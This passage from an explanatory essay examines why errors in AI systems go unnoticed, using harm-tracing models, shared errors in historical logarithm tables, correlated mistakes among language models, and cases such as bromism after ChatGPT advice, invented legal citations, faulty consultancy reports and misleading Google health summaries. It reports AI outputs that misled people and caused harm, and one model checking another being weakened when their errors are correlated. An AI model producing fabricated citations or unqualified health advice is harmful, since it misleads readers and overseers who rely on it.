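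An error can also stay hidden because the harm it does has other common causes. If an AI system waters a farmer's fields slightly too little and the harvest falls by 5 per cent in a dry year, the farmer may blame the weather. Medical regulators have better records but face the same difficulty. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports about AI devices from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical devices. It distinguishes a death that happens while someone is using a device from a death due to the device, and both from a death due to the AI in it. Two of the reports were labelled "death". Both were about a blood glucose monitor, and in neither case did the relatives' account suggest that the monitor was to blame. People can therefore wrongly blame a device for a harm as well as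 overlook one that caused it.

The harmed person may not know that an AI was involved. For example, a letting agency's AI screening system might confuse an applicant with a namesake who owes rent. She receives a polite refusal and looks for another flat, without thinking to ask for a correction. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect a harm with a device among the reasons for under-reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. The reports that people do file often lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent of reports on medical devices in general.

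Errors become harder to correct once somebody has discarded the source material. A clinic has an AI system write notes from recordings of consultations, and deletes the recordings after a week. One note states that the patient's sister is allergic to penicillin, but the patient had said that she herself was. A year later, a new doctor has only the note. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how systems with a memory may later treat something they stored in passing as established knowledge, and how weakly supported claims lose their original uncertainty when they become part of a polished document. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car. A customer who does so can have someone else examine the part. By deleting the recordings, the clinic has made a similar check of its notes impossible.

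Finally, the error may affect only rare cases. A payroll program might work correctly except for employees who adopt a child and change their hours in the same month. Most users and testers never encounter the error, and they trust the program because it works for everyone else. Babic and colleagues warn that an AI device can perform well overall but badly for one group or for a rare disorder, and that the FDA's category of "malfunction" fits such problems poorly. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* recommends monitoring medical algorithms after approval, as regulators do with drugs, partly because real-world use covers a larger and more representative population. That population will include more rare cases, but somebody still has to recognise them.

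### From an error to a harm

Many errors never do harm, because somebody corrects them or they make no difference. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes research on a language model that advised staff at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days and reported no serious adverse events that seemed related to the AI.

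This is good news, but a patient who became ill in the third week would not have counted as a treatment failure, and a trial of this size could miss a small rise above the usual number of failures. Researchers can also miss an effect when the harm appears late or has other common causes.

### How much harm comes before the first traced case

A simple model illustrates the combined effect of late harm and poor tracing. It counts harmful uses rather than errors, and its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates for any real system.

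Suppose that people trace each harm to the AI system with probability *a*. The chance that the *n*th harm is the first one they trace is

$$(1-a)^{n-1}\,a$$

and the expected number of harms up to and including the first traced one is 1/*a*. If *a* is 1/50, it takes 50 harms on average.

Suppose people use the system 100,000 times a day, one use in 10,000 is harmful, and the harm takes 90 days to become visible. There are then 10 harmful uses a day. The fiftieth happens on day 5, and its effect shows on day 95. By then there have been another 900 harmful uses, on days 6 to 95, whose effects have not yet appeared. Even if the developer corrects the error within the hour, the correction doesn't help those 900 people unless someone can find them while they can still be treated.

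In general, with *r* harmful uses a day and a delay of *D* days, the number of harmful uses by the time the first traced harm shows is on average

$$\frac{1}{a} + rD$$

| Harmful uses a day | Chance of tracing each harm | Delay in days | First traced harm shows on day | Harmful uses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 50 | 90 | 95 | 950 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 90 | 91 | 910 |
| 10 | 1 in 50 | 9 | 14 | 140 |
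| 0.1 | 1 in 50 | 90 | 590 | 59 |

Better tracing makes little difference for a system in heavy use. If people traced one harm in 10 instead of one in 50, they would prevent only 40 of the 950 harmful uses, whereas a test that revealed the harm after 9 days would prevent 810. With a hundredth of the traffic, better tracing would prevent more harm than the test, because nearly all of the 59 harmful uses happen while people wait for a case that someone can trace. At that level of use, the error survives for more than a year and a half.

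The reports about AI devices don't show how many harms went unreported, so drugs are probably the best comparison for *a*. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. The value of 1 in 50 matches the upper end of that range, so it is pessimistic but not absurd.

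Even severe drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, reports were made for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. The chance of tracing a harm seems to depend a great deal on where it happens. Even when there is a report, somebody still has to work out that the drug, or the AI system, was the cause.

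The number varies widely around the average of 50. People have about an even chance of tracing at least one of the first 35 harms, but nearly a one in 20 chance of tracing none of the first 150. A single traced case may not convince anybody. If the developer acts only after three, the third appears on average on day 105, after 1,050 harmful uses.

### When extra cases disappear in the totals

People can also discover an error without tracing any individual case if they notice that burns or complaints have become more common. Whether they notice depends on how many there were to begin with.

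Suppose that a country's hospitals record 10,000 burns from radiotherapy in an ordinary quarter. If the burns occur independently of one another, the total varies by chance from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$$

The total will lie between 9,800 and 10,200 in about 19 quarters out of 20, so an excess well under 200 will probably go unnoticed in the totals.

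An error that burned one extra patient a day would add 90 cases a quarter. The total would then exceed 10,200 in about 14 per cent of quarters, compared with about 2 per cent without the error. A statistician who saw such a total could still reasonably put it down to chance.

If the 10 harmful uses a day in the earlier example all caused burns, they would add 900 cases a quarter, which is nine standard deviations and hard to miss. But a general-purpose AI system that gives bad advice on many subjects may cause ten different kinds of harm. If each kind has its own 10,000 ordinary cases a quarter and gets 90 extra ones, none of the ten totals will look unusual. Because of the delay, none of the extra cases would be visible in the first 90 days, so the first full quarter of them would not be complete until about day 180.

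In theory, counting cases for long enough would reveal the error, because the excess grows in proportion to time and the random variation only with its square root. After five quarters, an error that adds 90 cases a quarter has added 450, while the standard deviation of the total is about 224. But the usual number of cases rarely stays the same for that long. If hospitals start recording burns slightly more thoroughly and the count rises by 1 per cent, that adds 100 cases a quarter, more than the error does.

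Rare harms are much easier to detect. If there were normally 100 cases a quarter instead of 10,000, the standard deviation would be 10, and 90 extra cases would almost double the total. So an error can hurt many more people before anyone notices if it causes a common injury than if it causes a rare one.

Comparing patients whose treatment involved the AI system with those whose treatment did not would help to separate the error from the background, but somebody would have to know which patients were in which group. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that the reports on AI devices don't show how many people were exposed, and rarely separate the AI's part in a problem from that of the hardware, the data transfer, the workflow or the user. Without exposure counts, it is hard to interpret the finding by Babic and colleagues that more than 98 per cent of the reports they studied concerned fewer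 than five devices. Those devices might be worse than others or more widely used, or their manufacturers might be more diligent about reporting.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model makes three assumptions that are not quite true: harms are independent of each other, the rates stay constant, and there is one error that never changes.

The model is too pessimistic in some respects, because harms are often not independent. If thirty patients in the same ward developed burns in one week, the nurses would notice, even if a single burn would not have made any of them suspicious. Tracing one case to its cause also makes people examine the next more closely.

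Treating *a* as known is too optimistic. Suppose that people trace 3 in 100 of the harms from half the errors and 1 in 100 from the other half. The average is still 1 in 50, but the expected number of harms up to the first traced one is about 67, not 50, because the errors that are hard to trace last much longer. If nobody can trace the harms, their number has no upper limit, and only the totals could reveal the error.

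The rates also change, particularly when a system is new and becoming popular. If daily use rose steadily to double its starting level over the 90-day wait, the effects of about 1,350 harmful uses would not yet have appeared, instead of 900.

Developers also update their systems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis which found that 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. An update on day 30 might happen to remove the error, which would limit the damage to 300 harmful uses. But the first patients would not fall ill until day 91, and an investigator who tested the current version would find nothing wrong with it. Unless somebody had kept the old version and a record of who used it, the investigator would probably conclude that the AI was not the cause.

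### What reading would change

A beneficiary has only the results to go by, so the conditions that matter most to her are those that make a result hard to trace to its cause: the harm appears late, it has other common causes, or she doesn't know that an AI was involved. Helen faces all three. The last is the easiest to remove, because the hospital could tell her that an AI system supplied a figure for her dose. If she then developed a burn, she might ask whether the figure was right. This would improve the chance of tracing the harm, but it would not make burns appear sooner, and in a heavily used system most of the damage comes from the delay. It would help her more if somebody at the hospital checked the program before the first treatment.

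A consumer can sometimes find the error before it does harm. He then doesn't have to wait for the harm or work out whether something else caused it. He can save the source while it still exists and, if he is able, compare the output with it. Reading the output can even help with rare cases, since people usually know their own circumstances better than a tester does. An employee who has just adopted a child and reduced her hours may be the only person in the company likely to notice that her payslip is wrong.

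Wu's experience with a single AI agent system gives some support to this. The system had 22 silent failures, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person found about 70 per cent of them by looking at the system's output, while the automated tests mostly kept passing. However, that person owned the system and knew what its output should look like. Wu also included only failures that someone eventually found and investigated, so those that every reader missed are not counted.

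Reading gives much less protection when the output looks normal and the reader doesn't know what should be there, as with Omar's summary.

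## Why can many sources agree and all be wrong?

Omar cannot see what his summary leaves out. A matching summary of the same study from a second AI system would probably reassure him, but both systems might leave out surgery because the study's own conclusion doesn't mention it. People who used printed tables of logarithms had a similar problem for about 250 years. They could compare many tables, but nearly all of them were based on the same two books.

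### Tables that their users could not check

The logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. A person with a table of logarithms could therefore replace a long multiplication with an addition and a few look-ups. Calculating a single entry from scratch would have taken much longer than the multiplication it saved.

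Navigators used such tables to find a ship's position, surveyors used them to work out distances from angles, and insurers had their own tables for annuities. Unlike the volumes of logarithms that Popper imagined, these had many readers, but they saw only the figures and not the calculations. Campbell-Kelly (1987) describes in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* how Thomas Colby, who ran the official survey of Ireland, needed about 250 sets of tables for his men in the field and encouraged his friend, the mathematician Charles Babbage, to produce them.

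Errors were common in printed tables. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer, wrote *The Calculating Engine* (1834) to promote a machine Babbage had designed to calculate and print tables. He took forty volumes of tables at random and found more than 3,700 errors acknowledged in their own lists of corrections. In *Automatic Computation*, Swade warns that Lardner played up the errors to entertain lecture audiences and ignored how much users had corrected the tables over the years.

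The astronomer John Herschel compared an undetected error in a table of logarithms to an undiscovered sunken rock, because nobody can tell what ships may have been wrecked on it. Lardner names no ship in his catalogue of errors, though he had every reason to mention a wreck. Popular histories still sometimes blame tables for actual shipwrecks.

Many of the errors in logarithms were also too small to cause a shipwreck. An error of one unit in the seventh decimal place of a logarithm makes a calculated distance of 1,000 kilometres wrong by about 23 centimetres. The largest of the 19 errors that Lardner lists from one respected table would make it wrong by about 230 metres. Errors in other tables, such as those for the moon's position, might have misled a navigator more seriously. Even then, bad weather or a bad observation could explain a wreck just as well, and the ship's calculations would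 often have been lost with it.

### Six mistakes in twenty tables

People used to check tables by comparing them. They assumed that if two tables gave the same figure, it must be right, because two computers (then the word for people who did calculations) were unlikely to make the same mistake.

While Babbage was preparing his table for Colby, a comparison of earlier tables revealed six errors that several of them shared. According to Lardner, a wider search found the same six in thirteen sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six sets from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set at the Royal Society. The earliest table to contain them was Adriaan Vlacq's, published in Gouda in 1628.

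*Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012) reprints Babbage's account of the Chinese volumes from his 1827 paper on errors common to many tables. The volumes had no title page or preface and acknowledged no source, but they contained exactly the same six errors as Vlacq's tables. Babbage called the conclusion that they were copied from Vlacq "irresistible".

Shared errors are evidence of copying because each entry has only one right answer but many wrong ones. Correct entries match whether or not one table was copied from the other, so they are not evidence of copying. Suppose an independent calculation gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, always by putting one of nine wrong digits in one of ten places, with each error equally likely. The chance of repeating a particular error is then 1 in 90,000, and the chance of repeating all six is about 1 in 5 × 10²⁹.

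Two of the six errors are hard to explain as mistakes in calculation. In the neighbouring entries for 57,628 and 57,629, the last five digits should be 35475 and 10836, but the tables had 35875 and 10436. According to Lardner, the 4 and the 8 came loose during printing, stuck to the ball that spread the ink, and were put back in each other's places. Someone who calculated both logarithms afresh would have no reason to swap a digit between them.

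Roegel notes that Babbage may already have known where the Chinese table came from, since Georg Vega's table of 1794 mentioned it. That would make the discovery less dramatic, but the argument is just as good. By the same argument, the agreement of twenty tables on the logarithm of 57,628 was no more evidence than Vlacq's page alone.

Vega's table and the later printings of François Callet's might have seemed independent because they were free of the six errors. In *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms*, Edward Sang, who spent decades calculating logarithms afresh, compared his results with Vlacq's entries from 20,000 to 30,000 and found 42 errors, 41 of which Vega had kept. Editors had removed the errors they knew about, but the tables still shared the others.

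Babbage made the same mistake. Campbell-Kelly shows that he started from Callet's table instead of recalculating the logarithms, and had the proofs read nine times in all against tables by Callet, Hutton, Vega, Briggs, Gardiner and Taylor. All of these went back to Henry Briggs and to Vlacq, who had completed Briggs's work. A Trinity College Dublin catalogue note gives a slightly different account, in which Babbage compared tables and recalculated the entries where they differed. Neither method would find an error that all the tables shared.

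In an 1872 letter, *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, Sang traced a misprint in Vlacq's logarithm of 52,943 through the tables of Sherwin, Taylor, Callet and Hutton to the 1841 printing of Babbage's. The misprint was also in Sang's own new table, in the part he had not calculated himself. A reader in Milwaukee pointed it out to him 244 years after Vlacq published his table.

### When separate workers make the same mistake

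Copying explains the shared errors in the logarithm tables, but people can also reach the same wrong answer independently. In the 1790s, the French government had Gaspard de Prony produce an enormous new set of tables with nearly a hundred human computers. At least two of them calculated each number separately. Lardner reports many occasions when three or more of them returned the same wrong result.

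Two people working separately also made the same mistake in calculating the position of the star χ Cephei for an Astronomical Society catalogue. Their figures agreed to the last digit, and the man who examined the catalogue did not notice the error. When the astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, he got the same wrong figure. He found the mistake only when he went through the calculation a second time. Evidently the calculation contained a step where careful people tended to make a mistake.

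Language models can share errors in two ways. Developers train them on much of the same text, so they can pick up the same false statement. Some questions are also so misleading that several models answer them wrongly even though their training text contained no wrong answer to them.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two sources each give a wrong answer with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sources always fail together. The probability that both are wrong is

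$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5 per cent of the time. When the first source is wrong, this correlation raises the chance that the second is also wrong from 10 to 55 per cent.

The last column of the table assumes yes-or-no questions, on which two wrong sources necessarily agree.

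| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Second wrong when first is wrong | Agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

A second source still helps at ρ = 0.5, but its agreement lowers the chance of error only from 10 to 6 per cent. If the sources were independent, agreement would lower it to 1.2 per cent.

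More sources may not help much. One way to get a correlation of ρ is for all the sources to copy a common original with probability ρ and otherwise to work independently. The chance that *n* sources are all wrong is then

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,p^n$$

At ρ = 0.5, adding a third source lowers the chance that all the sources are wrong from 5.5 to 5.05 per cent, and adding more can never bring it below 5 per cent.

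The same formula applies when several AI systems judge the same person. Suppose five employers use models that each reject one suitable applicant in ten by mistake. If the models' errors were independent, all five would reject about one suitable applicant in 100,000. With a common cause at ρ = 0.5, all five would reject about one in 20.

### How often language models share errors

Researchers usually measure how often models make the same mistake with multiple-choice questions, because it is then clear whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. If each question has four options and one right answer, two models guessing at random would still agree a third of the time when both are wrong.

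The study finds that models' errors are correlated, and much more so when the models share a developer or a basic architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models. This may be partly because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and some of those have one especially tempting wrong option. The study notes that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth.

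Greater accuracy brings less protection than one might expect if the models' errors also become more correlated. Suppose two weaker models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, and two stronger models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5. Each stronger model makes half as many errors, but the chance that both are wrong falls only from 7.2 to 5.5 per cent.

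*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If each model had independently missed half the questions, all 37 would have missed about one question in 137 billion. But questions differ in difficulty, so the 160 shared failures don't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods.

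If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options on these 160 questions, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23 per cent of them on average. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. In six of these seven cases, however, the test was at fault, because either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous agreement among models can therefore be good evidence of a faulty answer key, though the study describes such cases as exceptional.

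How often two models give the same wrong answer also depends on which two they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times. For any two models, this gives 25 pairings of answers per question. Among the pairings with at least one wrong answer, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent across the four pairs of models that the paper illustrates.

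Someone who compares two models' answers and investigates only when they differ will miss only the errors where both models give the same wrong answer. With the most similar pair of models, they would miss nearly half of the cases in which at least one model was wrong, and with the least similar pair, about one in fifty. The lower figure does not by itself make the least similar pair better, because the share also falls if one model is wrong much more often than the other.

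### When one model checks another

Companies often have one model check another's work because this costs much less than paying a human reader. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second, equally accurate model answers the same questions. If their errors are independent, the second model will contradict 90 of the wrong answers, leaving 10 undetected. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will contradict only 45, leaving 55 undetected.

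The correlated models let more errors through, but they would also look better to a manager who cannot see the right answers and takes fewer disagreements as a sign of quality. They disagree on only 90 of the 1,000 questions, while independent models would disagree on 180, including 90 on which the first model was right.

The problem affects the scores people use to choose models. Developers and researchers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. In the example, a judge that marks answers correct when they match its own would score the first model at 82 per cent if their errors were independent and at 91 per cent if ρ = 0.5, although the model's true accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases. A model that tends to make the same errors as the judge can therefore rank above a slightly more accurate one that doesn't.

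A model checks a summary more reliably when it has evidence to compare it against. If Omar gives a second system the study and asks whether the summary omits any restriction on who took part, that system has to look for something specific in the methods section. This is a better check than asking for another summary, even if both systems come from the same developer.

### When AI-written text becomes a source

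Circular sourcing happens when several sources appear to support a claim but all of them got it from the same source. Suppose an AI system wrongly states that a small museum closed in 2019, and a travel site publishes the statement. A second AI system finds the travel site and repeats the claim, and a blogger copies it from the second system. A careful reader will find two websites and two AI systems that agree, although nobody has checked with the museum.

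The personal wikis Karpathy proposed can do the same on a smaller scale if the model later cites a page that began as one of its own answers.

Human writers made such errors long before AI systems did, including in accounts of Babbage's table. Campbell-Kelly found that a 1953 book credited Babbage with computing the table and that a 1982 biography implied the same, although Babbage had copied and corrected Callet's. According to History of Information's *The Most Widely Used Work of Computer Pioneer Charles Babbage*, nobody found further errors in any of the later editions. This is false, because Sang had reported one in 1872. Campbell-Kelly's paper, which the web page lists as a reference, mentions a check published in 1962 that found two serious errors and 450 tiny ones in the entries above 100,000. An AI system that summarised the web page faithfully would repeat the false statement, with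 a citation.

AI systems may make the copying harder to recognise. Vlacq's misprints were copied digit for digit, which let Babbage identify them. A language model usually rewrites a claim in new words, so the copies no longer look alike. A reader can still look for an odd detail that several sources share, such as the same wrong date, but a plain false statement may have no such detail.

An error can survive in copies after the original is corrected. The *Opus Palatinum*, a collection of trigonometrical tables from 1596, had errors throughout its first 86 pages. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated these pages and published them in 1607, but by then people across Europe owned the uncorrected book. When Johann Carl Schulze compiled his tables in 1778, he used an uncorrected copy in Berlin and reproduced all the faulty pages, as Lardner recounts. Similarly, a model that learned a false statement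 from an old version of a website may keep repeating it after the owner has corrected the page.

### How to get independence back

A second source can still help. Someone found the 19 errors that Lardner lists by comparing Michael Taylor's table with an unpublished French manuscript. Eighteen of Taylor's errors were mistakes in carrying a digit. The manuscript's author had calculated his table without knowing of Taylor's work, so most of the two men's mistakes fell in different places, and the tables disagreed wherever only one of them was wrong.

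Calculating an answer another way can also expose an error that repeating the first calculation would miss. Since 52,943 is 11 × 4,813, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of 11 and 4,813. Anyone with Vlacq's ten-place table could have added those two entries and seen that the result did not match the entry for 52,943. Seven-place tables are not precise enough for this check, because their rounded entries add up to 0.7238086 (leaving aside the whole number 4 in front), the same wrong figure that the misprint had produced in those tables.

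A check on an AI system's answer is more likely to catch an error if it doesn't share the error's possible cause. If the training text may have contained a false statement, a model from another developer may not help, because it may have been trained on the same text. Searching the original records would help. If the system may have reasoned wrongly, a calculator or a database query may be a better check than another language model. Tests that an AI system writes for its own program can share the program's mistake, so it matters who decides which results count as correct.

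People can also measure independence instead of assuming it. Suppose a company gives two models 1,000 questions with known answers. Each gets 100 wrong, including 55 that both get wrong. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is then about 0.5, and the company knows roughly how little it gains by using one model to check the other. A somewhat less accurate model that makes different mistakes may be the better checker. The result holds only for similar questions and for the versions tested.

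The most convincing checks compare an output with the world. Astronomers could test rival tables of the moon's motion by observing where the moon was, however many of the tables had copied one another. If the reference table behind Helen's dose program were wrong, a second program based on the same table would repeat the error. A measurement at 20 cm would reveal it unless the detector was also faulty, which is a reason to calibrate the detector against a different standard.

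Gathering fresh evidence can take a lot of work. Sang's logarithms filled 24 manuscript volumes by 1874. If nobody has tried the lower dose on patients without surgery, finding out whether it works for them would take another clinical study. Omar can check whether the patients in the existing study had surgery much more easily, by opening the study.

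## How did the errors come to light in documented cases?

Omar and Helen are invented, so the writer knows where the errors in their stories are, but in real cases somebody has to find them. The same questions apply to each case: who relied on what, who had read it, what check existed, what exposed the error, how long that took, and who suffered for it. Four of the five cases here involve AI systems. The fifth, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, was ordinary software, but judges and a public inquiry have examined it in more detail than almost any AI failure.

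### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had accidentally poisoned himself. After reading about the harm done by table salt (sodium chloride), he was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it in place of salt for three months.

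He was a consumer of the answer, since he read it and acted on it, and apparently nobody else saw it. His nutrition studies at college inspired the experiment but didn't teach him about the dangers of bromide, which a pharmacist could have explained.

What gave the poisoning away was a blood test that seemed to make no sense. Doctors often take the level of sodium, which carries a positive charge, and subtract the levels of chloride and bicarbonate, which carry negative ones. The difference, called the anion gap, is normally positive, because blood also contains negative substances that the calculation leaves out. The man's was

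$$141 - (126 + 36) = -21$$

His chloride looked far too high because the laboratory's instrument counts large amounts of bromide as chloride. The doctors talked to Poison Control, ruled out other explanations and concluded that he probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning. A bromide test later found 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

The test couldn't show where the bromide came from. When he arrived, the man did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him in psychiatric care against his will. He told them about the salt and ChatGPT only when he was getting better. If he hadn't, they would have had a puzzling case of bromism and no reason to connect it with AI. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

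Bromism is now rare, which also helped expose the error. In the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions. If the man's experiment had only raised his blood pressure, his doctors would probably not have asked what he had been reading.

The doctors did not have the man's chat log and write that they will never know for certain what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the answer he received was about another use, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been true, and the error was in applying it to food. The case is therefore strong evidence that he poisoned himself but much weaker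 evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. When Live Science contacted OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms.

### References that did not exist

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, filed a brief in a New York federal court. It cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find them and told the court two weeks later. Judge Kevin Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) describes how the lawyer who did the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and got the answer that it was. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000.

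The lawyer had read what ChatGPT wrote about the decisions, but the decisions themselves did not exist. An invented reference is unusually easy to expose because anyone who tries to open it finds nothing, but somebody has to try. In a claim for £89.4 million that the High Court in London discussed in June 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

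Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It held 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill AI (2026). Some of the increase may come from judges and opposing parties looking harder and from volunteers submitting more cases.

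With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out a case that settles before anyone checks the references.

Opponents in court have good reason to check a brief because they have money at stake, have access to legal databases, and must reply to it anyway. But checking takes time and money even when it succeeds. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a January ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York State's Supreme Court warned that these blunders waste the time and money of the other party and the court. They may also harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

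A citation to a real decision that doesn't support the claim is harder to detect, because the reader has to read and understand the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though these tools retrieve documents before writing an answer. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. A check that only confirmed that the case existed would therefore miss many of these errors.

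Consultancy reports contain the same kind of error, but nobody has to write a reply to them. In December 2024 the Australian government's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report came out on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department paid for the report and put it on its website without noticing that some of the references did not exist.

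Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. A journalist then asked the department about works including a book on the welfare agency Centrelink, supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Rudge told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the book and had known at once that something was wrong, though most readers would have found the title plausible.

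On 27 August, less than eight weeks after publication, the department forwarded a further query from the journalist to Deloitte, this time about court cases the report cited. The email is in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*. Deloitte's revised version appeared in October, and the firm agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. According to Newsday (2025), the original had also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. If that is right, the harm fell mainly on taxpayers and on the scholars to whom Deloitte had attributed work they had not done.

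KPMG's report *Total Experience*, about customer service and AI agents, stayed public for about eight months, from October 2025 to June 2026. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, exposed its faulty citations. *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how the company found the report through an automated search for reports with invented citations. GPTZero judged that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source. Some of the other 40 were misleading or too vague to verify, rather than invented.

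GPTZero profits from such discoveries, so its count deserves some caution. But organisations in the report could check it against their own records. UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing the circumstances. It did not say in its statement whether an AI system had written the false passages.

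The report also had errors outside its footnotes. It described a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights for the airline Emirates. GPTZero's investigators found that Sara is a physical robot and cannot change bookings. Checking the references would not have caught this, but anyone at Emirates who knew about the robot would have spotted it immediately.

Readers could sometimes have spotted an error without consulting another source. AB magazine, an accountancy journal, describes a 2025 report on loyalty schemes that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. The report's summary put the value of the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30 to 50 per cent of them unused, but a few pages later the report put the value of the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

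### Health summaries at the top of Google

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of Google's AI summaries, for which it had tried a range of health questions and shown the answers to charities, medical experts and patient groups. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* lists several of their objections. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this completely incorrect and potentially dangerous, because patients need to be well enough for treatment. Another summary listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

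People who searched had read the summaries, but reading alone may help little, as the answer about liver tests shows. It gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* quotes Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, who also pointed out that the numbers might not be the right ones for a reader's particular test and that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results. Many readers could have opened the linked pages or asked a doctor, but a patient who compared her results with the summary and felt relieved would have had no reason to do so.

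Google disputed the findings. It said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. Its own clinicians reviewed the examples and concluded that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". Google and its critics could both be right about the liver tests, because a range can be correct for the patients the source describes but misleading for the person reading it. Omar's summary could be misleading in a similar way, even though every sentence in it may be true.

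The same month, Google stopped showing summaries for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. Guardian reporters still got summaries by typing "lft reference range". Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that these were gone when other journalists tried the reworded searches several hours after the Guardian's article appeared, though Google still offered to answer the questions in AI Mode. Google left up the disputed summaries on cancer and mental health. According to Thubron's *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches*, the company explained that they linked to well-known sources and told people when to seek expert advice.

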